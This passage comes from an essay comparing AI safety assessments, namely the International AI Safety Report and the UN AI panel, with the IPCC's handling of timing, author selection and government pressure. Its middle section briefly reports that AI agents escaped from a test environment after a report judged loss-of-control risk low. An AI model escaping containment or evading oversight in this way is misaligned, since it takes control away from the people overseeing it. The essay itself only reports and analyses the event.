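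The first laboratory to pay for hostile replications and publish its failures will look worse than those that do neither. Navaie recognises this and looks to institutions to solve it. A journal or funder could require the checks from everyone at once, much as a regulator could penalise both companies in the racing game. That could lead to the gatekeeping that Bo and colleagues feared.

### Time, authors and politics

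A document that includes disagreement takes longer to write than one that ignores it. In late 2025, governments at the IPCC again postponed a decision on the timetable for its next reports. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that many want them in time for a review of the Paris climate agreement in 2028, while others want longer to examine the drafts.

AI changes faster than the climate, so delay does more damage. The first Safety Report was finished in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced striking results from a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication. The second edition concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a full loss-of-control risk. Five months later OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. The escape doesn't prove the conclusion wrong, but an official reading the report in August would have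 missed some of the most relevant evidence. The shorter updates published between the two editions help, though there is less time to review them. Five opponents can write an essay much faster because they answer only to one another.

The choice of authors can settle a dispute before anyone starts writing. *Order of scientific assessment*, a study of how the IPCC chooses its authors, argues that relations among them have reflected global economic and cultural dominance, despite attempts to counter it. The UN's AI panel has the opposite problem. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, so no country can have more than four, but the panel itself reports that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and that their companies develop nearly all the leading models. A panel drawn mostly from those two countries would know more about frontier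 AI but have less authority in other countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, calls this kind of balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy fragile.

Governments push hardest to change the wording that will be most widely read. *Politics of approval* describes the IPCC's approval session as where the political struggle over climate change is most visible, because sentences from the summary end up in ministers' speeches. According to Bommasani, scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence, but they have more difficulty preventing an omission. In 2014, governments removed figures grouping countries' emissions by national income from one summary. Some governments feared the figures would affect negotiations about who should cut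 emissions. The figures stayed in the full report, where far fewer people would see them.

The Safety Report does not ask governments to approve its text, which removes one way for them to put pressure on it, but a government can also put pressure on an assessment by staying away. The list of countries that nominated advisers in 2026 includes China, India and Britain but not the United States, although many of the report's writers work there. The United States also voted against the appointment of the UN panel's members in February 2026. The panel can still advise everyone else, but it cannot make American companies show it their models.
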